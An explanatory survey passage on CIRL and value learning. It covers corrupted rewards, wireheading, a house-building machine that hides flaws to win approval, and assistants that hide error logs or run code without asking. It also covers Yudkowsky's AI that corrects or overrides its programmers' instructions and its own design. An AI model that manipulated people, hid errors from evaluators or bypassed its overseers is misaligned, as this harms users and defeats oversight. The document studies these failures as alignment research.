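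Armstrong found the example unsatisfying because it relied on a misreading. He suggested replacing the person in the bathroom with a simple automated system that always chooses the same action, a substitution a programmer could easily make by mistake. The robot has no fundamental understanding of the difference between a human and a faulty program standing in for one. Everitt agreed that a person who acts irrationally in some state, for example because of drugs or propaganda, would fit much the same model. He preferred the sensory error because it shows the machine wireheading itself while the person stays rational. He also thought such an error plausible, since adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs, can make neural networks misclassify.

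### Checking one state against another

Everitt and colleagues prove that if any reward observation might be false in any way, no agent can do well. The worst-case loss of every policy is then at least half that of the worst possible policy. For example, a robot that distrusts the high reward it observes in the shower and bakes cakes instead cannot rule out that the cake reward is the false one.

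"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" assumes that only a limited number of states are corrupt, and compares two agents. One maximises the reward it observes. The other, like a CIRL machine, maximises the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. Both can do almost as badly as possible, even with only two corrupt states. If ten states might be corrupt and rewards lie between 0 and 1, each agent can average 0.9 less true reward per step than the best policy. The proof takes the state that an agent prefers after visiting them all and constructs a second world where the agent observes the same rewards. In that world, the preferred state has the lowest true reward and another state has the highest, but both give false readings. The agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it makes the same choice in both.

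A robot that treats button presses as evidence needs a way to find out which presses are false. In ordinary reinforcement learning it has none, because it learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the state is corrupt, the robot can't use observations from other states to check the reward it receives there.

An agent can escape this circularity if it can also learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose at most one of two states is corrupt, and the agent can observe both states' rewards from either one. If it observes rewards of 0 and 1 from the first state and the same pair from the second, those must be the true rewards, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. If the agent could observe only its current state's reward, three possibilities would remain.

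If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward function when it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. With *q* = 2, observations from five states are enough, because at most two can be wrong, so at least three will agree on the true reward.

Everitt and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning a "borderline case". A person's action gives the machine evidence about the states that action might lead to, but these are usually only a few steps away, so the machine may have too few places from which to check a given state. In Everitt's example it has none, because the kitchen provides no information about the bathroom. Stories that describe many situations would give the machine more cross-checks, as would careful human evaluations received in a safe place such as the lab. For instance, a robot could ask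 someone in the kitchen whether they want it to stand in the shower.

This repair suits errors that depend on where the machine is, such as steam on a camera. A person who makes the same mistake everywhere would corrupt all the observations at once, and Everitt and colleagues say that irrational behaviour probably needs different assumptions. Everitt also notes that a group of corrupt states could support each other. The designers have to know the limit *q*, which has to count every state in such a group.

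When cross-checking isn't possible, the paper suggests that the agent choose a state partly at random. A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles, where the goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, observed an average reward of 0.92 but received an average true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.2 also observed 0.92 but received 0.74, although its results varied widely between runs. The method works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

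### People who can't play their part

Other failures occur when the machine observes every action correctly but misinterprets why the person took it. In 2016, participants in a colloquium series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment, described three cases where CIRL goes wrong even though the machine has a correct model of the world and assigns the best reward function a positive probability. In all three, the machine interprets the person's behaviour as optimal play, but the person can't play optimally. Random errors and slight biases don't prevent the machine from eventually learning the right reward, but these cases involve larger and more systematic departures from optimal play.

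One person has circular preferences. Given two options at a time, they choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Given all three, they choose A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:3. The machine considers two reward functions equally likely. Both assign 0 to A, but one assigns 10 to B and 5 to C, while the other assigns 5 to B and 10 to C. Showing all three options carries a penalty of 1.

The machine has no reason to accept the penalty for showing an option that is worthless under both reward functions, so it offers B and C. The person takes B, and the machine becomes confident that B is best. If it had offered all three, the person would have chosen C half the time and B a third of the time. Offering A and B would have exposed the problem, because the person would have taken A, which is supposed to be worthless. But both reward functions predict that the person will choose B from that pair, so the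 machine expects to learn nothing from offering it. The machine wrongly assumes that a single reward function explains all the person's choices. No ranking of the options fits what the person does, so it is hard to say how much they lose, but the machine should have remained uncertain.

In the second case, someone wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The machine has the solution. CIRL assumes, wrongly in this case, that the person acts optimally and so could solve the puzzle if they wanted to. A hint would then be useless, so the machine doesn't give one if doing so reduces the reward even slightly. The person gives up. Someone able to solve the puzzle would give up only if they didn't care about it, so the machine infers that this person doesn't care and never offers a hint. If the solution is worth 10 units of reward to the person and a hint subtracts 1,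 they miss out on 9 each time.

The third case involves manipulation. A machine builds houses, and the person approves each one or has it torn down. The machine can build honestly, leaving any flaws visible, and 80% of these houses turn out flawless. Or it can hide the flaws, which it does perfectly. It doesn't know whether the person minds this, and considers two reward functions:

| Outcome | Person minds manipulation | Person welcomes manipulation |
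|---|---|---|
| Honest house, approved | 10 | 10 |
| Manipulative house, approved | −100 | 11 |
| House torn down | 0 | 0 |

An optimal player who minds manipulation would tear down every manipulative house and get 0. Let *p* be the probability the machine assigns to manipulation being welcome. An honest house is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and a manipulative one is worth 11*p*. The participants took manipulation to be the cooperative solution, which for a single house is true only if *p* is above 8/11, or about 0.73.

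When the machine builds several houses, trying manipulation can be worthwhile at a much lower *p*, because the machine learns from the person's response to the first house how to build the rest. At *p* = 0.5, trying manipulation lowers the expected value of the first house by 2.5. It also has an even chance of raising the value of every later house from 8 to 11, an expected gain of 1.5 per house. With three houses, trying manipulation first is worth 24.5 and building honestly is worth 24. At *p* = 0.1, trying manipulation first is better only if there are more than 24 houses to build.

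The real person can't see the hidden flaws and approves the house. The machine takes the approval as proof that manipulation is welcome and builds every later house the same way. If the person does mind, each of these houses is worth −100 to them, which makes this a case of reward hacking. The false assumption is that the person can recognise manipulation and respond to it as they would wish.

In the exchange titled *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, Christiano allowed two exceptions to his claim that Bayesian machines don't manipulate people. The builder fits neither. It works from a model of the person, not a hand-written updating rule, and in that model its actions don't affect θ. It also isn't trying to obtain a false approval. It expects approval with probability *p*, so its average belief after the experiment is still *p*. It manipulates because, in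 this game, building a manipulative house is the only way to find out whether manipulation is welcome. In Taylor's heroin example, the machine could learn just as much without giving the drug. If the builder could ask the person whether they mind hidden flaws without giving up any reward, it would have no reason to run the experiment.

The MIRI participants had a worse agent in mind, one that correctly predicts how the person will respond but still interprets the response as optimal play. This is Taylor's agent with two inconsistent models, and it does have an incentive to manufacture approval.

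### A manipulative first move

Armstrong blames the assumptions that the person knows the reward parameter θ and that they are rational or err only in a particular random way. His post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* illustrates this with a game. No action earns a reward on the first move, but the machine can use that move to manipulate the person, for instance with drugs or effective propaganda. If it does, the person behaves from then on like someone with a different θ. Suppose the machine can earn 90 by satisfying the manipulated person and 50 by satisfying the person as they were.

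The machine could treat the manipulated behaviour as a mistake and look for the real preference behind it. Armstrong replies that behaviour alone can't show which part is the mistake, so the machine would need extra information. A list of all manipulative actions would be enough, but designers who could write one would already have solved the problem.

Alternatively, the machine could explain all the behaviour by a single compound reward: "satisfy what I want now, but if you drug me, satisfy what I want then". CIRL rules this out because its reward depends only on the current state and actions, not on what the machine did earlier. If designers allow rewards that depend on the whole history, the machine is formally only learning a fact settled before the game began. In practice, it drugs the person because 90 is more than 50. Armstrong objects that the person never had this compound preference,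 only the ordinary one.

He considers rescaling the two halves of the compound reward so that neither is easier to satisfy, which would remove the pressure to manipulate. But the machine would have to recognise which rewards are compound, and a suitable change of definitions turns the ordinary reward into the compound one. Favouring simple explanations might not help either, because someone on heroin looks a lot like a creature that maximises the activity of its opioid receptors, and such a creature is much simpler than a real human.

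A commenter pointed out that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation. Both players see the whole state, and the machine can't see θ, so the person's state of mind can't be part of the state. Modelling a drug that changes what someone wants would require a hidden mental state that the machine's actions can alter. Christiano's equation is correct for the game as defined, but the definition leaves out the kind of action that worries Armstrong. Another response in the comments was that these failings are minor, because no AI can be expected to work out what someone wants if they can't work it out themselves.

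### Hiding information that the person could use

CIRL also assumes that both players see the whole state of the world, whereas real assistants search the web and show their users only a summary. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study games in which each player sees only part of the state, and ask whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goal would ever hide information from them.

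Under their definition, an action interferes with the person's observations if another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward would have given the person strictly more information. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second by blurring the first or discarding parts of it, but could not produce the first from the second.

When an assistant shares a person's goal, it often has reason to be open with them. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns on logging, the person sees any error message and runs the experiment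 only when it will work, which raises the expected value to 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to get good ratings from people. Earlier work had shown that such training can reward hiding error messages. That is true reward hacking, because the system gains at the person's expense.

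They prove that the assistant never needs to interfere if it knows nothing that the person doesn't, because a person who receives extra information can always ignore it and act as they would have without it. But they find three situations in which hiding information is beneficial.

An assistant may interfere with what a person sees because it has no other way to communicate what it knows. For example, a person asks for a list of the versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. The assistant can remove versions from the list but can't send a message. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that any choice works. Each removal counts as interference, since the full list contains more information than a shortened one. But a person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list, because it shows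 which versions are compatible.

For this reason, Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies, and prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere in this second sense. They also show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world even if the assistant interferes, which is why they call it interference rather than deception. However, people rarely know a real assistant's policy.

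Private information can also make the assistant act without waiting for permission, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their example, an assistant has code to delete files on a computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

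| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person does best to approve only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better to run code for the old system immediately and ask only about code for the new one, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The person gains on average when the assistant bypasses them, even though they are perfectly rational. An assistant can always wait if the person knows everything it knows, as in the original off-switch game. However, Garber and colleagues show that between this case and its opposite, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant wait less often.

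The second reason for interference is to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone choosing between two computers has a mild preference about the brand of processor, worth 1, and a strong preference about whether the machine has a powerful graphics chip, worth 10. Later, the assistant will have to choose for them between a machine with such a chip and one without. If neither computer on offer now has the chip, the person picks their favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about the stronger preference. It can learn that preference by making one of the computers look as if it has the chip. If all preferences are equally likely, an honest display is worth 1 now and 5 later. The false display is worth 0.5 now, because the person gets their favourite brand only half the time, and 10 later.

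The person could achieve the same total of 10.5 with an honest display by using their choice as a code, where the left computer means "graphics" and the right one means "no graphics". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because both players would have to agree on the code beforehand and the person would have to ignore which computer they prefer.

Communication removes both of these reasons. If the assistant can send the person everything it knows, some optimal pair of policies has no interference, and the person can take what they see at face value. To find out what the person wants, the assistant also needs to receive messages from them. With messages going both ways, the person can choose computers in the obvious way and tell the assistant about graphics. The theorems assume that messages take no time or effort and are perfectly understood. Emmons and colleagues expect interference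 to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text, because reading takes time and the two may misunderstand each other.

### When less information leads to better choices

The third reason for interference is human error, which can lead the assistant to interfere even if neither player has anything private to communicate. In the example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, for an average of 4. The assistant can show either the full manual, which identifies the better setting and gives its value, or a short summary, which only identifies the better setting.

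Someone who always chose correctly would get 4 on average with either the manual or the summary. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 is assumed to make more mistakes when less is at stake. After reading in the manual that the better setting is worth only 1, they choose the wrong one 27% of the time. With the summary, they choose as if 4 were at stake and are wrong less than 2% of the time. They get 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant shows the summary. The assumption about mistakes accounts for the whole difference. Emmons and colleagues offer the intuition that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length.

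They also ran a simulation to measure how much an assistant should hide. A person chooses one of five products. Each product has two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees only the first attribute and tends to pick the product where it is highest. The assistant sees the second attribute of some products and can hide products from the person. The researchers averaged the results over 30,000 trials for each setting, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100.

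When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to making the choice itself. With a more reliable person, hiding too many products wasted what the person knew. The two extremes can be calculated exactly. If the assistant sees the second attribute of two products, the average values are:

| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always picks the highest visible attribute |
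|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

When the assistant has no private information, each product it hides from the reliable person lowers the result. If it sees the second attribute of all five products, it does best by hiding two or three, which raises the average to 1.42. The simulated person infers nothing from the missing products, and the study included no human subjects.

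In these examples the person gains from the interference, but only if the assistant's model of them is right. An assistant that assumes β = 1 will show the summary of the command. If the person's β is 0.5, they will choose the wrong setting 12% of the time with the summary, but 3% when they learn from the manual that 7 is at stake. They would average 3.71 with the manual and 3.52 with the summary. The assistant still shares the person's goal, but hiding the manual makes them worse off. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they are withholding something and let them override it, so this person could ask for the manual.

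## The case for modelling what causes human preferences

An assistant that hides the manual from someone it has misjudged fails because its model of why people make mistakes is wrong. The machine that withheld a hint was wrong about why someone gave up on a puzzle, and the house builder was wrong about why the owner approved of its work. One response is to give machines a better model of what causes human choices. What people do and say depends on their values, but also on what they believe, how far ahead they have planned, what tempts them and whether they slip up. A cause-modelling proposal is any scheme that infers values by modelling these causes together. If a choice came from a false belief or a lapse, the learner can attribute it to that without changing its estimate of the person's values.

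### A walk to a closed café

Suppose Mara prefers the coffee at a riverside café to the coffee she makes at home. On Monday she sets out to buy a cup, thinking the café is open. Her intention is her goal, together with the plan and beliefs behind it. The café has closed for repairs, so her behaviour is a walk along the river to a locked door. Her statement to a neighbour afterwards, that she just felt like some air, is untrue.

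A machine that watched her infers whether she is a coffee drinker or a stroller, starting with a probability of 1/2 for each. A coffee drinker values the café's coffee at 2, coffee at home at 1 and a walk without coffee at 0. A stroller values the walk at 1 and staying at home at 0, and doesn't care about the café. The machine's model includes the café's closure and treats people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 2.

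In CIRL both players see the whole state of the world, so the machine assumes Mara also knows. A coffee drinker who knew would expect a reward of 0 from the walk and 1 from staying at home, and would walk with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. A stroller would walk with probability 0.88. So when Mara walks, the machine lowers its probability that she is a coffee drinker from 0.5 to 0.12.

The machine's model can also include a variable for what Mara believes. The café gave little notice, so the machine assigns a 90% probability to her thinking it was open. A coffee drinker who thinks so expects 2 from the walk and 1 from staying at home, and walks with probability 0.88. Averaged over both beliefs, a coffee drinker's probability of walking is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 0.80. A stroller still walks with probability 0.88, so the probability that Mara is a coffee drinker falls only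 to 0.48. On Tuesday she has seen the notice on the door and stays at home, which a coffee drinker would do with probability 0.88 and a stroller with probability 0.12.

| Evidence so far | Coffee drinker, without a belief variable | Coffee drinker, with a belief variable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Monday: walks to the closed café | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Tuesday: knows it is closed, stays at home | 0.50 | 0.87 |

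Mara's walk fits both explanations, so the belief variable doesn't reveal her tastes on Monday. It does stop the machine from learning something false, so the machine doesn't have to use Tuesday's evidence to correct Monday's error. A machine without the variable would spend Monday evening planning walks for her, and would score well on a reward function that isn't hers.

### False beliefs and temptation

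Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers preferences, beliefs and biases at the same time. Their example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats smoking as this person's preference may predict the next cigarette very well and still get the person's values wrong.

The bias they study is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something *d* time steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. It explains why someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Thirty days later, the same person changes their mind and takes the $100.

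In their main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her, a meal at the café is worth 12, and *k* = 1 with time in minutes. The café is 7 minutes away and the nearest doughnut shop is 4 minutes away in another direction. At the start, the café is worth 12/8 = 1.5 and the doughnut 6/5 = 1.2, so she heads for the café. Her route passes a second branch of the doughnut shop, 2 minutes before the café. At its door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 12/3 = 4. Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee this change of mind. Beth has the same tastes but does foresee it, so she takes an 8-minute route that avoids the second branch. By that route, the meal is worth 12/9, or about 1.33, at the start, which is still more than the 1.2 for the nearest doughnut.

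If Alice makes no random errors, her walk implies that the café is worth between 9.6 and 18 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearest doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second shop. A learner that used only her final destination would infer that she prefers doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues' learner uses Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each combination of beliefs, tastes, impatience, foresight and random error is, given a person's choices. In one test, the person chose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian café once, when the route to the café avoided temptation. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version that didn't model impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as a random error.

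Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. Of 50 participants who saw the three choices, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This is close to the learner's 0.59 but also consistent with an even split. In another experiment, 40 participants saw someone take Beth's long route past a closed noodle shop and wrote their own explanations. Some said the person had wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. The learner's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the participants', and a false belief ranked above avoiding temptation for both.

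These experiments compare the learner's guesses about fictional walkers with people's guesses. They show that the learner reasons roughly as people do, but not that it is right about anyone's tastes. The paper lists finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

### Plans that fail

People also fail because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who plans for a limited time, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. This person's errors come from planning, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person knows the value of every action but sometimes picks a worse one.

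In one of their puzzles, a player moves through a maze to collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In one run, the player wants the blue gem and uses a key on a door that brings them closer to it. They should have collected two other keys first, and can now never reach the gem. An observer who assumes the player plans well has trouble explaining this move, but it makes sense as a short-sighted attempt to get the blue gem.

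The learner keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When it sees a new action, it extends any plan that has run out, gives more weight to guesses that fit the action, and replaces those with the least weight. The learner therefore doesn't need to work out the best way to reach every possible goal in advance, which Bayesian IRL has to do.

Three-quarters of the way through each run in the maze, the learner's top guess was right 74% of the time, compared with 33% for Bayesian IRL, which is no better than chance with three gems. However, the planning calculation for Bayesian IRL hadn't converged, so this doesn't show that Boltzmann errors are the wrong assumption. In a small taxi-driving task where it did converge, Bayesian IRL was right 92% of the time and the new learner 67%.

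Better evidence comes from comparing the new learner with a version of Bayesian IRL that avoids the convergence problem because it received the players' paths in advance. A quarter of the way through the maze, the new learner was right 74% of the time and this version 44%, although this version was slightly ahead three quarters of the way through. In a pilot study, eight people guessed the goals in ten runs, six of which involved bad or failed plans. Their guesses correlated with the new learner's at 0.89 and with the Bayesian IRL version's at 0.51. In one of these runs, the player turned back to fetch a second key. The people and the new learner changed their guesses about the goal, but Bayesian IRL did not, because it models undoing earlier steps as a fairly likely random error. When five real people played the maze, the new learner was right 79% of the time.

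A model of limited planning would help with the puzzle that someone can't solve without a hint. Suppose the machine starts with a 50% probability that the person cares about the solution, and assumes that someone who cares gives up 70% of the time because the puzzle is too hard, while someone who doesn't care always gives up. When the person gives up, the probability that they care falls to 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41, instead of to zero. If the solution is worth 10 to someone who cares and giving the hint subtracts 1, the hint has an expected value of about 3.1.

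Tan and colleagues want machines to understand how people fall short of their goals, so that a machine doesn't take failure as evidence that someone never had the goal. Their method chooses from a short list of final goals, up to 20 in the largest task, while people pursue an unlimited variety of goals, many of them only to reach others. People also make bad choices because they are still learning, and they improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models this improvement in two ways. In one model, the person's average loss compared with the best fixed behaviour shrinks to zero. In the other, the person gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational. For each model, the paper either proves guarantees for methods of inferring the person's preferences or proves that no such guarantee is possible.

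### What an evaluator thinks happened

Developers train many AI systems on human ratings, which depend on what the evaluator thinks the system did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rated the hand well when it was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its example, an assistant installs software and can send error messages where the user never sees them. When no error appears, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. An optimistic user rates the clean log above one with an error. Ordinary training treats this rating as a judgment of what actually happened, so the assistant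 learns to hide errors.

Their model gives the user a belief B(s | o), the probability that the events *s* took place given the observations *o*. The user rates an observation by its average value under this belief:

rating(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

Here G(s) is the true value of the events. The authors prove that if the same events always look the same to the user, a system that fails to learn the truly best behaviour from ordinary training will make its results look better than they are, give up some true value to make a good impression, or both. If the learner knows B, it can work backwards from the ratings to G. Sometimes this determines everything that matters about G, but sometimes many very different versions of G fit the same ratings. In small proof-of-concept experiments, modelling what the user could see improved the results.

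Nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events in their head, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). In one example, an evaluator judges code by whether it works, how simple it is, and whether it contains syntax errors or security holes.

Suppose the evaluator sees a working program, misses a security hole in it and rates it 1. A learner that knows the evaluator missed the hole infers that working code is worth 1 and learns nothing about the value of holes. Even a reward function that adds 5 for every hole fits this rating. Then the evaluator notices a hole in another working program and rates it −4. The learner can now infer that a hole is worth −5 and correct the value of the first program from 1 to −4, even though the evaluator never discovered the mistake. Lang and Forré prove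 more generally that the learner can recover the true values if every combination of features that occurs is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator sometimes believes are present. The evaluator can therefore miss a kind of fault often, as long as they sometimes notice it.

In practice, nobody can list an evaluator's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest using two versions of a large AI model, one to represent what really happened and the other to represent how the evaluator would understand it. The learner finds weights that predict the ratings from the second version, then applies the same weights to the first. To obtain the second version, developers could instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, train it further to do so, or use an earlier, less capable copy that might share the evaluator's blind spots.

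The paper calls this the most speculative part of its proposal and doesn't test it. A model can imitate a person's answers while still representing the truth internally. If it represents the security hole that the evaluator missed, the learner will attribute the good rating to the hole, which is the error the method was supposed to prevent.

### Faulty instructions and faulty designs

People's instructions can be mistaken too. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI treat its goals as hypotheses and its programmers' statements as evidence about them. In one of his examples, the AI is 90% sure that an action is good, and the programmer may approve, disapprove or say nothing:

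| Programmer's response | Probability if the action is good | Probability if it is bad | AI's resulting belief that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 80% | 1% | 99.86% |
| Disapproves | 0.01% | 90% | 0.10% |
| Says nothing | 19.99% | 9% | 95.24% |

In Yudkowsky's design, silence counts as slight approval because programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions. CIRL, introduced fifteen years later, treats evidence the same way. But Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to examine where the programmers' statements came from, which he called causal validity semantics.

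The AI would first learn from a typing error. The programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects it to "Friendly" and explains that a finger slipped. The AI learns that an intention produced the sentence and that something unrelated to the intention changed it. Yudkowsky calls this an extraneous cause, and the AI should restore what the programmer would have typed without it.

An AI that models what causes a preference can also correct for mistaken beliefs behind it. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both factions want fewer accidents. Suppose a programmer from this planet tells the AI to make cars keep left. The AI works out that the instruction comes from a wish to prevent accidents and a belief that driving on the left prevents them. If accident figures show that the right is safer, the AI keeps the wish, corrects the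 belief and directs cars to the right.

Errors can also enter between the programmers' intentions and the AI itself. A badly written line of code and a badly conceived goal system are both extraneous causes. The AI should therefore regard its own design as something its makers may have got wrong, and rewrite itself the way they should have written it.

Causal validity semantics would remove the motive for one form of reward hacking. Yudkowsky describes an AI that concludes its real goal is to satisfy its programmer and decides to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. Under these semantics, the rewiring would achieve nothing, because the programmer's approval matters only as an effect of their judgement, and the rewiring would produce approval with a different cause.

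The hardest case is an AI whose design errors affect how it looks for design errors. In *Re* (2002), a mailing list reply, Yudkowsky imagined a programmer discussing this with an AI called Aileen. The programmer says that if Aileen's makers are horrified by what it is about to do, they have usually built it wrongly. An exception would be selfish programmers who are horrified when their AI decides to help everyone. When Aileen asks how to tell the two cases apart, the programmer answers that selfish programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent, whereas people with a legitimate objection would not.

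Aileen then objects that if its basic reasoning were faulty, that reasoning would override the rule and Aileen would believe itself to be right. The programmer answers that defying programmers who are right may do permanent damage, whereas if Aileen gives way to programmers who are wrong, someone can probably correct the mistake later. Aileen accepts this and adds that if the programmers start contradicting what they taught it about recognising mistakes, just to get it to agree with them, they are more likely to be the ones who are wrong.

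The conversation describes how such an AI should behave, but doesn't give an algorithm for finding the causes of a statement or for deciding which are extraneous. Yudkowsky's guiding rule was that an effect can't be more valid than its causes. He called it fundamentally flawed because it has no stopping point. Everything anyone values has causes that go back to a time before life existed, when nothing was valid or invalid. His solution was for the AI's principles to check one another, starting from those it learned from its makers, though he said he was slightly unsure about it.

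### Values read from mental processes

All these learners start from what people do or say. Stuart Armstrong proposed starting instead from the small mental models in which people compare one situation with another. Within such a model, the person has a clear preference, which Armstrong calls a partial preference. On Monday morning, for example, Mara imagined two cups of coffee and preferred the one from the café. She didn't consider the price, the weather or what she would give up for it, so we can infer little from the comparison about cases where those things matter.

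The proposal is to collect many partial preferences and combine them into a single reward function, partly according to the person's own views about which preferences should count. Suppose someone says they really want money, and confirms it when the machine asks if they are sure. A machine designed on the assumption that people know their own reward function has no reason to ask anything else, and will start maximising money. One designed to treat the answer as a partial preference will look for situations where the person would have money without the things that usually go with it. It might ask whether they would still want to be rich if they couldn't buy anything and everyone despised them.

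In the comments on *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, the reader who considered CIRL's failings minor also asked whether any other scheme handled confused or irrational people better. Someone replied that the issue was a fundamental problem and linked to Armstrong's research agenda on combining a person's preferences. The agenda describes an approach but leaves open how a machine would identify a mental model in a real person.

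Brain recordings are one possible source of evidence. Yudkowsky suggested that a very advanced AI could scan a programmer's brain to find out why they held a belief they couldn't explain. He mainly meant to show that the reasons behind a judgement are physical facts, so there is something for the AI to discover. Some evidence also suggests that models of behaviour can capture part of what happens in the brain. Lang and Forré cite a study in which researchers trained a large model to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The model's internal representations then helped to predict brain activity during the same tasks.

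A brain recording could help the machine infer whether Mara is a coffee drinker. Suppose it shows a certain signal 80% of the time when someone finds that they can't have the coffee they expected, and 10% of the time otherwise. If the signal appears when Mara reaches the locked door, the machine can raise its probability that she is a coffee drinker from 0.48 to 0.88 without waiting for Tuesday. But this works only because the machine has already been given information about how disappointment appears in the recording. It still needs a human model, which now has to cover the brain as well as behaviour.

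### The agents behind the machine

In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a scheme called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The machine works out who its user is by looking for the agents that caused it to exist. An agent is a precursor if the machine wouldn't be running had that agent behaved differently. The engineer who switched the machine on is a precursor, but the engineer's manager and the owner of the chip factory might be too. The machine therefore needs to classify precursors to pick out those it should serve. It then infers their utility function and uses it as the reward function for its actions.

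To infer the utility function, PreDCA asks how hard it would be to do as well by chance:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent's policy)

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function U. A utility function is therefore more probable if it is simple and if few random policies would satisfy it as well as the agent's actual policy does. Suppose the shortest program for U₁ is three bits longer than the one for U₂, and that one random policy in a thousand does as well as the agent by U₁, compared with one in ten by U₂. U₁ then has a weight of 1000/2³ = 125 and U₂ a weight of 10, so U₁ is 12.5 times as probable. No program can compute K(U) for every U, so a working version of PreDCA would need approximations.

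### How far this departs from CIRL

In CIRL, θ is already a hidden cause of what people do. Adding Mara's belief *b* changes only the human model:

P(a | θ) = Σ P(b) · P(a | b, θ)

Evans and colleagues go further and put tastes, beliefs and biases into a single hidden parameter, which they also call θ. An assistance game can use either version, and later versions of CIRL have relaxed its original assumptions about what people see and how rational they are. Lang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of assistance problems. Learners that infer beliefs, biases and plans are therefore better described as improvements to CIRL's human model than as alternatives to CIRL.

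The learners of Evans and colleagues and of Tan and colleagues only watch, so they also need a rule for choosing actions, which CIRL provides. A machine that combined one of them with a policy of maximising its current best guess about human preferences would have the same fault as the delivery robot that avoids its user to escape correction. CIRL makes the machine value future evidence, and a richer human model helps it interpret that evidence.

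A richer model also creates a risk, because a machine that can attribute people's actions to mistakes can attribute their objections to mistakes too. This is why the robot that was 99% sure the letters were junk bypassed its owner. Armstrong's objection about drugged behaviour also applies, because the designers have to tell the machine what counts as a mistake.

Yudkowsky's causal validity semantics make the prior over θ, the human model and the rules of the game all open to correction, whereas CIRL fixes them. Inverse reward design makes one component open to correction, the written reward function. Nobody has shown how to do this for a whole design, and Aileen's objection explains part of the difficulty.

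Armstrong rejects the assumption that θ exists before the machine starts to learn. If a reward function has to be built from partial preferences, the machine's questions can influence the result, and Christiano's equation no longer applies. Unlike a CIRL machine with a correct model, a machine that builds the reward function with the person might therefore have an incentive to steer it towards something easy to satisfy.

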